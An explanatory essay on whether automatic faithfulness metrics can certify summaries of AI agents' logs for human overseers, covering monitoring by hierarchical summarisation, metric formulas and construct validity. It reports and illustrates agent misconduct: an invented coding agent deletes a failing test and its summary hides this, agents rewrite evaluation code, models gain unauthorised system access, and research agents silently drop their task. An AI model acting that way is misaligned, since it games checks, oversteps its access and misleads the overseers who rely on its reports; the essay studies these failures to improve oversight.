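# Can automatic faithfulness metrics vouch for summaries of AI behaviour?

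## Summaries of AI behaviour and what makes one faithful

A summary of AI behaviour is a short account of what an AI system did, written for someone who will not read the full log. Most such summaries now concern agents, which are systems that use a large language model to work through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files or browsing the web. The readers are people who oversee AI systems, such as a developer who gave a job to a coding agent, a safety team that watches how customers use a model, or an evaluator who has to report how a new model behaved in a test. Usually a language model writes the summary, and often it is the same model that did the work.

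Language models sometimes put things into a summary that have no basis in the source text. Researchers working on news summarisation ran into this problem well before today's agents existed, and they developed faithfulness metrics to detect it. These metrics automatically score how well a source supports its summary. They could also check summaries of agents' logs, in far greater numbers than human reviewers could manage. It is less clear what an overseer could conclude from a high score, and the answer depends partly on why people read these summaries.

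### Why overseers read summaries

A summary of AI behaviour condenses a source record, which is the full log or transcript of what the AI system did. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, says this record usually contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) and the outputs that come back. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, would also include the agent's configuration, its written reasoning, error messages and, in a test, the grader's decision.

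A single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for searching them. When the AI Security Institute ran agents based on nine models through 71 computer-security puzzles, it collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. Longer tasks produce much longer transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it once would take about 650 hours, and reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the length of transcripts.

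Someone who checks only the result of an agent's work, and not the record, can miss what the agent did. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers users who once made each decision in a project and now supervise an agent that makes them faster than the users can follow. To build test cases, Sun, Yan and colleagues changed working software so that it contradicted its documentation but still passed every existing test. In one illustration, the altered program scored answers by similarity of meaning where the documentation called for an exact match. A user who saw only passing tests would have no reason to look further. Approaches that an agent tried and dropped can be even harder to find. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, points out that these do not appear in the final artifacts, so a reader has to search the middle of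 the log for them.

Besides being long, a source record may hold customers' private conversations or a bank's internal documents, which few people are allowed to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent through an automated analysis meant to preserve users' privacy. In September 2026 Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* described months of work between Anthropic and eight members of a financial-sector risk group. They had to settle, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Under rules like these, a summary may be all that most overseers get.

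### Monitors' summaries, work reports and audit records

Overseers meet condensed accounts of AI behaviour in several forms, and the forms differ in who writes them and what the reader does next.

A monitor's summary comes from a model that runs separately from the agent or chatbot it observes. The summary often covers many sessions, and a safety team reads it to decide where to look more closely.

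A work report is the message in which an agent tells its user what it did and achieved. The agent is writing about itself, and the reader is often about to accept the work. The AI Security Institute lists misreported progress and omitted information among the things that a pass rate alone can hide. A separate body of evidence covers how often coding agents' reports go wrong.

An audit record is for someone who wants to find out, months later, what happened, so it has to preserve the source record as well as any summary of it. Pilditch and colleagues describe Transect, software that produces such records. Language models label the phases of a run, and each label links to the transcript turns behind it. The software also stores the models' settings and decisions so that outsiders can re-examine them. The developers worry about analysis that nobody can reproduce, which they describe as "replacing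 unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

Events in 2026 showed that stored records are valuable but can go unread for months. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a letter citing Anthropic's own account, US Rep. Casar's office dated the earliest incident to April and complained that nobody had noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its stored evaluation transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

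A blog commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), retells a smaller episode from the risk report Anthropic published that August. Researchers had set several Claude agents to search for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. They followed the work mainly through automated scores, the datasets and summaries. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones, and other agents did the same. The scores looked normal, and three days passed before someone, puzzled by the slow progress, opened the notebook. The summaries may have been incomplete without containing any false statements.

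The same commentary mentions an agent that deleted a large number of tasks. The team could not work out why because the execution logs were missing. A faithfulness metric would not have helped, because it needs a source record to compare the summary with.

### Hierarchical summarisation at Anthropic

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance by clicking buttons on websites. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team watches for abuse of the feature. The standard tool is a classifier, a model that scores each exchange for harm. Classifiers do badly with something like a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by clicking in bulk, because a single request to click a button could just as well come from somebody testing a website.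 They also tend to catch only the harms their designers listed in advance.

The team's method has two stages. In the first, a language model reads one whole interaction (the prompt and response, including any images), which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It then writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, most often all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing and analyses potential harms. The team prompts the model to cite representative interactions, so that a human reviewer can open them and check its inference about the overall pattern. The prompt can also define tiers of harm, with examples. The model then assigns a tier, which the team uses to choose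 what people should review.

The team told the model to flag overtly harmful use even when the list of harms did not describe it. This worked at least some of the time. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which the specification had not explicitly covered.

Everything in the second stage rests on the first, so members of the Safeguards team checked interaction summaries by hand. They compared them with the original prompts and responses, drawing on real use and on internal red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker. The raters answered two questions about a summary. Was it accurate, in the sense of containing no hallucinated content? And was it complete, in the sense of capturing all the important aspects? They had four answers to choose from:

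| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yes | Fully accurate, with all relevant information |
| Mostly | Minor deficiencies |
| Partially | Major deficiencies |
| No | Misleading, or missing critical information |

The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a 2024 model. Raters scored 96% of them "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

Those are good results, and they come from people who had read the originals. "Mostly" is a lenient pass mark, though. It fits the purpose, which was to decide whether a user was doing harm, since a wrong detail about the layout of a web page will rarely change that decision. But 96% is then the share of summaries with no major inaccuracy, and the share with no inaccuracy at all may be lower. Errors also accumulate on the way up. If 4% of interaction summaries had a major inaccuracy and a usage summary drew on 300 of them, about twelve of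 the 300 would be seriously wrong on average. (The team rated a deliberately varied sample, so the rate in ordinary traffic could differ.)

Usage summaries were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences about broad patterns. A reviewer can't tell from any single interaction, for example, whether an account belongs to a click farm. The team therefore built the checking into its daily work. Reviewers read the usage summary first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the model that wrote the summary also picked the citations. Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They also compared the model's harm classifications with the reviewers' verdicts, measuring precision (the share of flagged cases that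 were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the system flagged), and revised the prompt to improve both.

This procedure begins with summaries that look suspicious, so it misses those that wrongly look harmless. If a usage summary had made a click farm look like website testing, a reviewer would have had no reason to check the originals. What the reviewers learned about reliability therefore applies mostly to summaries that raised an alarm, and much less to those that did not. Estimates of recall have the same problem if the only verdicts available are for cases that somebody opened.

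Checking by hand is slow and must be repeated for each new model or prompt. Sumers and colleagues said they were focusing on automated measures of summary quality so that they could test summarisation techniques more efficiently. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) lists harmful cyber use as a second area where the company applies the summarisation method, and reports that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens. A faithfulness metric is an obvious candidate for automating the part of the quality check that concerns accuracy.

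### An invented log

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix how its billing program rounds totals. Here is the source record, cut to eight lines.

1. Task from the user: fix the rounding of invoice totals in `billing.py`, and push when the tests pass.
2. Agent opens `billing.py`.
3. Agent edits `billing.py` so that it rounds the total once instead of rounding every line.
4. Agent runs the test suite. Output: 41 passed, 1 failed (`test_refund_total`).
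5. Agent opens `test_billing.py`.
6. Agent deletes `test_refund_total` from `test_billing.py`.
7. Agent runs the test suite. Output: 41 passed, 0 failed.
8. Agent pushes both changed files to the shared repository.

A test in this setting is a small program that checks whether the code does what it should, and to push is to send the changes to the copy of the code that the whole team uses. The overseer receives this summary:

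> The agent changed how `billing.py` rounds invoice totals. The new totals match the accounts department's figures. The last test run before the push had no failures.

Each sentence in the summary makes one claim, a single checkable statement. Line 3 of the log supports the claim about rounding, and lines 7 and 8 support the claim about the last test run. The log contains nothing about the accounts department's figures, which the agent never opened. The summary omits line 6.

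Real agents do comparable things. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from published evaluations in which agents rewrote evaluation code to report success regardless of their performance, or returned hard-coded solutions. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center found and fixed cheating in its own evaluations with the help of AI tools that read transcripts.

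### What "faithful" means

A summary is faithful to its source record if the record supports every claim in the summary. The record supports a claim if a careful reader could infer the claim from the record alone. Many papers call faithfulness "factual consistency".

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used a similar idea to define hallucination. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any text that the source document did not support, except for paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. The sentence about the accounts department is extrinsic. "The agent deleted `billing.py`" would be intrinsic, because the log contains both a deletion and that file, but not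 the deletion of that file.

Under this definition, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. The billing summary fails this strict rule, while a more lenient count would give it two out of three. Metrics differ in whether they approximate the strict rule or the count, and in how they calculate it. A summary that the Anthropic raters marked "Mostly" accurate would also fail the strict rule if its minor deficiency was an invented detail.

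Developers sometimes write the requirement into the summariser's instructions. *GenMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, includes a prompt that requires "faithful, reusable trajectory summaries" and rules out invented tools, sources, calculations or evidence. The prompt in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) limits the summariser to describing observable actions and edits, without inferring whether they were correct or what unobserved reasoning lay behind them. This second prompt is a fairly good working version of the definition. A metric would be useful because a model can still break such instructions.

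**Factuality** is truth about the world, whatever the source record contains. If someone in accounts later compared the figures and found that they matched, the second sentence of the billing summary would be true but still unfaithful. If a bug made the test software print "0 failed" when a test had failed, the third sentence would be faithful but false.

Summarisation researchers have not agreed on how to treat true additions. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and the annotators found them in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, meaning that they added information not in the article, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems were tiny by present standards, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to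 2016, though the article had not given the year. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable if they make for a better summary. That seems reasonable for news but is harder to defend for oversight, where the reader wants to know what happened in one particular run. An overseer who reads that the totals match the accounts will naturally assume that somebody checked. If the claim was a lucky guess, that assumption is false even though the claim is true.

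**Completeness** is the degree to which a summary includes what its reader needs from the source record. To judge it, one goes through the record and checks whether the summary includes what matters, whereas judging faithfulness means looking for each of the summary's claims in the record. An empty summary is therefore perfectly faithful, since it contains no claim that could fail. Without its sentence about the accounts department, the billing summary would pass the strict rule, even though it still wouldn't mention the deleted test. Completeness, unlike faithfulness, also depends on the reader. A manager who counts finished jobs may need only lines 3 and 8, but the engineer who has to approve the change needs line 6 most. Anthropic's raters rightly scored accuracy and completeness separately. How much omission damages real summaries is an empirical question.

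In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, faithfulness also depends on which text counts as the source. A usage summary can be faithful to the interaction summaries it was built from even if one of them misdescribes its interaction. A metric that compared each layer only with the layer below would miss that error when checking the usage summary. Citations help if they lead back to the original interactions, but not every tool ensures this. Transluce warns in the documentation for Docent, its transcript-analysis tool, that each step of an analysis can cite only the items it received directly, not those that earlier steps cited.

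The word "faithfulness" has another meaning in AI research. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers ask whether that text reflects how the model arrived at the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this mechanistic faithfulness in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. To study it, researchers have to measure or alter the model's internal activity. A summary's faithfulness depends on how accurately it represents another text, so anyone with enough time can judge it by reading both.

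Suppose the billing log also had a line in which the agent wrote that the refund test was obsolete. A summary that reported the agent *wrote* this would be faithful, whether or not the remark had anything to do with the deletion. A summary that said the agent deleted the test *because* it was obsolete would go beyond the record. Li and colleagues raise a related problem. When providers release a summary of a model's reasoning in place of the reasoning itself, the summary may drop hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their experiments also give a reason not to treat evidence about one property as evidence about another. In one, they altered a direction in a model's internal activity linked to its reasoning about software vulnerabilities, and some of its verdicts changed, which is relevant to mechanistic faithfulness. But a panel of language models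 that had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer graded that model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, below the 53% that would have come from giving every analysis the most common grade.

The eight lines would usually be thousands of steps that nobody is going to read. If a summary of those steps gets a high faithfulness score, when may an overseer rely on the summary because of that score?

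## How faithfulness scores are computed

Two faithfulness metrics can both give a summary 0.9 while measuring different things. They may take different texts as input, split the summary into different units and combine the results differently. Researchers have developed five main approaches since 2002, from counting shared words to asking a large language model whether each claim holds. The billing summary is short enough to score by hand, so it can show how some of these approaches treat an invented sentence and a deletion that the summary doesn't mention.

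### Word overlap with a reference

The oldest automatic scores don't use the source. They count the n-grams that the summary shares with a reference, which is a model answer written by a person. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "last test run" is a 3-gram. The best-known of these scores are BLEU (2002), which was designed for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), which became the standard for summaries.

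BLEU starts from n-gram precision, written $p_n$, which is the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (If the reference contains an n-gram once, it can match only once, so repeating a word gains nothing.) The formula takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

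Here *c* is the length of the summary in words and *r* the length of the reference. The penalty prevents a summary of three or four safe words from getting full marks. A summary half as long as its reference keeps only 37% of its score.

ROUGE-*n* divides by the length of the reference instead:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{reference } n\text{-grams that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

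This is a recall measure. Many papers report its harmonic mean with precision, called F1.

Suppose a colleague skimmed the billing log and wrote this reference:

> The agent changed how `billing.py` rounds invoice totals. The last test run before the push passed.

The reference has 16 words. A summary that is identical except that it ends in "failed" matches 15 of 16 single words, 14 of 15 pairs, 13 of 14 triples and 12 of 13 four-word sequences. BLEU falls from 1 to 0.93 and ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.94, although the summary now reports the opposite test result. In a 100-word summary, changing the last word in the same way would lower BLEU only from 1 to 0.99.

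If the summary instead ends in "had no failures", which the log supports, three words fail to match instead of one and BLEU drops to 0.82, so the true version scores lower than the false one. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where chance differences in wording partly cancel out, but an overseer usually wants to know about one summary. Later scores such as BERTScore compare learned representations of words rather than their spelling, which helps with paraphrase, but they still need the reference.

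The need for a reference is the larger obstacle for summaries of AI behaviour. The scores take very little computation, but somebody has to read the log to write the reference, and the summary exists because nobody has time to do that. The scores also correlate poorly with human ratings of summaries. They are still in use, however. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) complain that recent evaluations of reasoning models and small models still rely heavily on similarity to a reference.

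### Questions put to both texts

If a summary agrees with its source, a question about the summary should have the same answer in both. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) turned this idea into QAGS, a metric that needs no reference summary. It works in four steps.

1. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
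2. A question-generation model writes questions that would have those answers. QAGS generates 100 candidates and, after filtering, keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary.
4. QAGS compares the two answers by the words they share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages over all the questions.

In one of their examples, the generated summary of a rugby report said Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. Asked who had scored their first try of the season, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so the question scored 0. Readers can see from the two answers which words in the summary are wrong, which they could not tell from the score alone.

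For the billing summary, a likely question is whose figures the new totals match. The summary contains an answer and the log doesn't, so the score falls, as it should. But comparing answers word by word can give a supported claim a score of 0. If the question is how many failures the last run had, the answer is "no" in the summary and "0" in the log, which share no words. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which name the same organisation but would also score 0. QAGS also generates its questions from the summary, so none will be about the deleted test, which the summary leaves out.

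QuestEval, the metric that Scialom and colleagues built, does put questions from the source. Its precision half works like QAGS. For the recall half, it generates questions from the source document and estimates the probability that the summary contains an answer:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_q W(q)\; P(\text{summary answers } q)}{\sum_q W(q)}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The weight *W(q)* is the question's importance, which a model learns from news articles and their human-written summaries. A question about an article counts as important if the human summary answers it.

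So QuestEval could lower the score for the missing deletion, because the question "Which test did the agent delete?" has an answer in the log but not in the summary. The size of the drop depends on *W*, and since its weights are learned from news editors' choices, there is little reason to expect them to rank a deleted test high. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that importance depends on the reader: the buyer and the seller in a contract may want different things from a summary of it. The recall half also gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. Because the formula merges the two halves, a low score doesn't show whether the summary invented something or left something out.

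Generating and answering so many questions is slow. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) timed several metrics on the same graphics processor with news articles of about 33 sentences. QuestEval processed 23 articles a minute, while one simple classifier processed 13,900. Even so, *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarisation in low-resource languages, still describes QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks.

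### Entailment between source and summary

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates three probabilities: that the hypothesis follows from the premise, that it contradicts the premise, and that it does neither. With the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, the first probability can serve as a faithfulness score. The log neither supports nor contradicts the sentence about the accounts department, so a metric that checked only for contradictions would not flag it. Metrics in this family therefore usually use the probability that the claim follows from the source.

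Models trained on general entailment data did badly at first, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier for the task. The classifier, FactCC, compares each summary sentence with the whole document. They had no large collection of labelled errors, so they generated one from news articles. Correct examples were sentences copied from an article, or translated into another language and back. A program made incorrect examples by swapping a name, a number or a pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not".

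This produces a large amount of training data at almost no cost, and the resulting model is the classifier that processed 13,900 articles a minute in the timing test. Its weakness is that it was trained only on errors that somebody wrote a rule for. Those rules covered the mistakes that summarisers of the time made most often, but none of the rules adds a new sentence about an event that never happened, which is the error in the billing summary.

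Laban and colleagues went back to general entailment models and argued that earlier researchers had given them texts of the wrong size. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences. In one demonstration, a model that received a whole article and a whole three-sentence summary gave a 0.91 probability that the summary followed, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. SummaC splits both texts instead. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that summary sentence *j* follows from source sentence *i*, the simpler version of the metric computes

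$$s_j = \max_i E_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

Each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that supports it best, and the metric averages these scores. In the demonstration, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the invented sentence now stood out. A second version of SummaC uses the whole distribution of probabilities for each summary sentence, not just the highest. It was somewhat more accurate, but its low scores are harder to trace to a cause.

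Kryściński and colleagues had warned against comparing single sentences, because the support for a claim may be spread over several. For example, the claim "The last test run before the push had no failures" depends on both line 7 of the billing log, which reports the clean run, and line 8, which shows the push coming straight after it. Because neither line is enough alone, SummaC might mark down the claim even though the log supports it.

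Laban and colleagues compared text units of different sizes by measuring balanced accuracy against human labels. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful summaries that a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. With one entailment model, splitting both texts into sentences raised the simple version of SummaC from 56% to 70%. With a model trained on more varied data, it scored 72% whether or not the texts were split. Splitting therefore helped the weaker model most, and it may not help newer ones.

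Entailment metrics are fairly fast. SummaC handled about 435 articles a minute in the timing test, roughly nineteen times as many as QuestEval. But the number of comparisons grows with the product of the source's length and the summary's, so a 10,000-line log with a 20-sentence summary would require 200,000 comparisons.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used a small entailment model, run on a local machine, to score 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model took the trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. Williams calls entailment the preferred automated proxy for faithfulness, though other work from the same year relies on LLM judges.

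### Models trained to check claims

Another approach is to train a small model specifically for this task, using far more or far better examples than standard entailment datasets offer. AlignScore (2023) uses more examples. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), its training data came from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, all converted into pairs of a context and a claim. To score a summary, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores. SummaC uses the same calculation with smaller pieces of the source.

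AlignScore used 4.7 million training examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model that did better with 35,000. Of these, 14,000 were synthetic cases designed to be hard and produced in two ways, partly using GPT-4.

One method starts from a claim, such as "The agent deleted a failing test", and builds documents around it. GPT-3.5 breaks the claim into its smallest facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For this claim they could be "`test_refund_total` failed on the first run" and "The agent removed `test_refund_total`". GPT-4 then writes one passage that contains all the sentences and supports the claim, and further passages that each leave one sentence out. It also checks that the claim no longer follows from those passages. The small model therefore trains on the same claim with nearly identical documents and opposite labels, and has to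 learn to combine evidence from different sentences.

The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence. A program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary sentence the remaining text still supports.

The finished model has 770 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. It takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. Claims that score above 0.5 count as supported. On ten datasets with human labels, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4.

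Two features of this training limit what an overseer can conclude from the score. GPT-4 wrote the examples and supplied most of the judgements behind the labels, so the small model has learned GPT-4's idea of support, including its mistakes. The synthetic documents also averaged fewer than 200 words of ordinary prose, which is quite different from an agent's log. The model gives no reasons for its scores either, so a developer who wants to know which part of a sentence failed has to split the sentence and check the parts separately.

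### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or check another text. The simplest kind receives the source, the summary and a description of the quality to rate, and returns a rating, typically from 1 to 5. Some judges are general models with a careful prompt, as in G-Eval. Others, such as Themis and Prometheus, are fine-tuned for rating. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) describes such evaluators as widely used, both for scoring and as a signal for training other models.

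A judge assigns a probability to each possible rating before it outputs one. Instead of taking only the most likely rating, a developer can compute an expected rating:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

This gives finer distinctions than five whole numbers, but a 4 still has no fixed meaning because a rating isn't a count of anything. When Vasava and Jiang put wrong names into summaries, Themis typically rated them 2 and Prometheus typically rated them 1. Themis typically gave a 4 to summaries with tense errors, which don't change the facts. A threshold that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

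A direct judge has the whole record in its input, if the record fits, so it could in principle notice the deletion in line 6. Whether that affects the rating depends on the prompt. A judge told to check only whether the log supports the summary's statements would disregard the deletion if it followed its instructions. The overseer also could not tell from a rating of 3 whether the judge had objected to the deletion or to the accounts department.

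Claim splitting makes the result easier to interpret. One model call breaks the summary into separate factual claims, and further calls check each claim against the evidence. The score is the share of claims that pass. FActScore, published in 2023, established the method for biographies that language models write from memory. A biography of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 claims, so checking every claim against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons. FActScore measured factuality, because its evidence came from outside documents rather than a source the model was summarising. Later metrics based on it check claims against the source instead, so they measure faithfulness.

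Splitting a sentence into separate claims can reveal an error that is easy to miss on first reading. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a sentence about a news interview, which says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, and that experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims: that airlines hold this view about weather, that they hold it about labour, and that experts disagree with them on each. The claim that experts disagree about weather fails, because the expert in the interview accepted the airlines' point about it.

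Yet the same study found little gain in accuracy. It split each sentence, had GPT-4 check the parts and counted the sentence as supported only if every part passed. Average balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%. Among the smaller checkers, some improved and some got worse. The test ran GPT-4 and a range of older metrics on the same 13,000 claims, which allows a comparison of costs. (QAFactEval is a later relative of QAGS.)

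| Approach | Checker | Cost of 13,000 claims, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | QAFactEval | $1.87 |
| Entailment | SummaC | $0.85 |
| Trained for the task | AlignScore | $0.20 |
| Trained for the task | MiniCheck | $0.24 |
| LLM judge, whole sentences | GPT-4 | $107 |
| LLM judge, split claims | GPT-4 | $212 |

Cheaper models have since made splitting affordable on a large scale. Zhou and colleagues had 28 language models summarise 1,800 conversations, and DeepSeek-V3.2 split the resulting 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million claims. A splitter can introduce errors, so three other models voted on whether each claim came from its summary, and the researchers discarded the 0.22% that failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checked the remaining claims against the conversations. The whole study, including the writing of the summaries, cost about $2,300, or less than five cents per summary.

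The choice of judge still affects the result. On 2,625 human-labelled claims, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a balanced accuracy of 87% and GPT-4o reached 77%. Even the better judge's error rates on supported and unsupported claims therefore average about 13%.

### Minimum and mean

After scoring each claim, the metric combines the scores into a single number. This is usually the minimum, which corresponds to the strict rule, or the mean, which corresponds to the lenient count.

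Assume a perfect checker for the billing summary. The claim about rounding scores 1, the claim about the accounts department 0 and the claim about the test run 1:

$$\min(1, 0, 1) = 0, \qquad \frac{1+0+1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The mean also depends on how the splitter divides the text into claims. If it split the first sentence into two claims, that the agent changed `billing.py` and that the change concerned rounding, the mean would rise to 0.75 and the minimum would stay at 0.

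Most of the metrics above use the mean, although the minimum seems to fit the definition of faithfulness better. When Laban and colleagues tried both in the simple version of SummaC, the mean reached 72.1% balanced accuracy and the minimum 68.8%. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) offers a plausible explanation as speculation: averaging smooths out a scorer's random errors, whereas a single score that is too low can determine the minimum.

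The effect grows with the length of the summary. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another. A fully faithful summary with 20 claims would pass the minimum only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), and an overseer would have to investigate false alarms the other 64% of the time.

The mean, by contrast, can be too lenient. One fabricated claim among 20 leaves a score of 0.95, whether it concerns a file name or a deleted database. GPT-5's summaries in the conversation study had an average faithfulness of 96.4%. Across all the models, a summary contained about 22 claims, and at that length 96.4% means roughly 0.8 unsupported claims per summary. If the errors fell at random, only about 45% of such summaries would satisfy the strict rule. Real errors probably cluster, and some of them will be the judge's own, so the true share could be quite different and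 can't be calculated from the average alone.

Small changes in a mean are just as hard to interpret. Williams found that giving the summarisers extra medical literature raised mean entailment by 0.0125, a statistically significant improvement. Slightly higher probabilities on many sentences could produce this increase without any unsupported sentence becoming supported. Williams therefore also measured the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5, which rose by 0.0130. For ten-sentence summaries, this would mean about one more supported sentence in every eight summaries.

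A metric that returns probabilities also needs a threshold before anyone can act on its scores. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using human-labelled examples from that dataset. A team that monitors agents may have no labelled summaries of its own logs to use this way. The MiniCheck researchers used the midpoint of the scale because they wanted a checker that would work on new material without adjustment.

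Different versions of the billing summary show how much the scores depend on the method. BLEU and ROUGE-1 below use the colleague's reference, and the minimum and mean again assume a perfect checker.

| Summary | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The billing summary as the overseer received it | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same without the accounts sentence | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
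| The same without the accounts sentence, plus "The agent deleted a failing test." | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| The colleague's reference with "failed" for "passed" | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.50 |

The per-claim scores detect both the invented sentence and the false test result. ROUGE-1 does not separate these errors from harmless rewording, and BLEU scores them above it. However, the per-claim scores are 1 both for a summary that omits the deletion and for one that reports it. BLEU gives the summary that reports it a lower score, because the added words are not in the reference.

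If the colleague had read line 6 and added the sentence about the failing test to the reference, ROUGE-1 for the original billing summary would fall from 0.94 to 0.73. Adding any other sentence of that length that the summary lacks, such as one about opening a file, would lower the score about as much. Zhou and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they scored completeness separately from faithfulness. They needed a list of the key facts in each conversation, so they had Gemini 3 Pro propose candidates and review them, and four researchers then ruled on the ones it had rejected.

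## Construct validity and the argument from a score to trust

An intelligence test produces a number, but nobody can inspect intelligence directly to check whether the number is right. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and the literature on it centres on construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the property it is named after. A metric that gives a summary 0.9 for faithfulness raises the same problem.

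### When no criterion is good enough

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed statistical property of a test. They measured it by how closely the test's scores agreed with another measure, called the criterion. That is enough for an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle and only wants to know whether the scores predict good work.

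*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where the criterion may be no better than the test. One imagined example compares a sign of "compulsive rigidity" in a drawing test with psychiatrists' ratings of the same trait. When questioned, one psychiatrist reveals that he called an easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. If the test and the psychiatrist disagree, there is no reason to assume the test is wrong.

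They propose instead to work out what else should be true if the score measures the property, and then check whether it is. They call this web of expected relations a nomological network. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should correlate with how much people sweat after bad news, with friends' ratings of how tense they are and with other anxiety scales, but not with social class or career plans, since those correlations would suggest that the test measures ambition. Each confirmed prediction adds some support. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the problem could be the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment.

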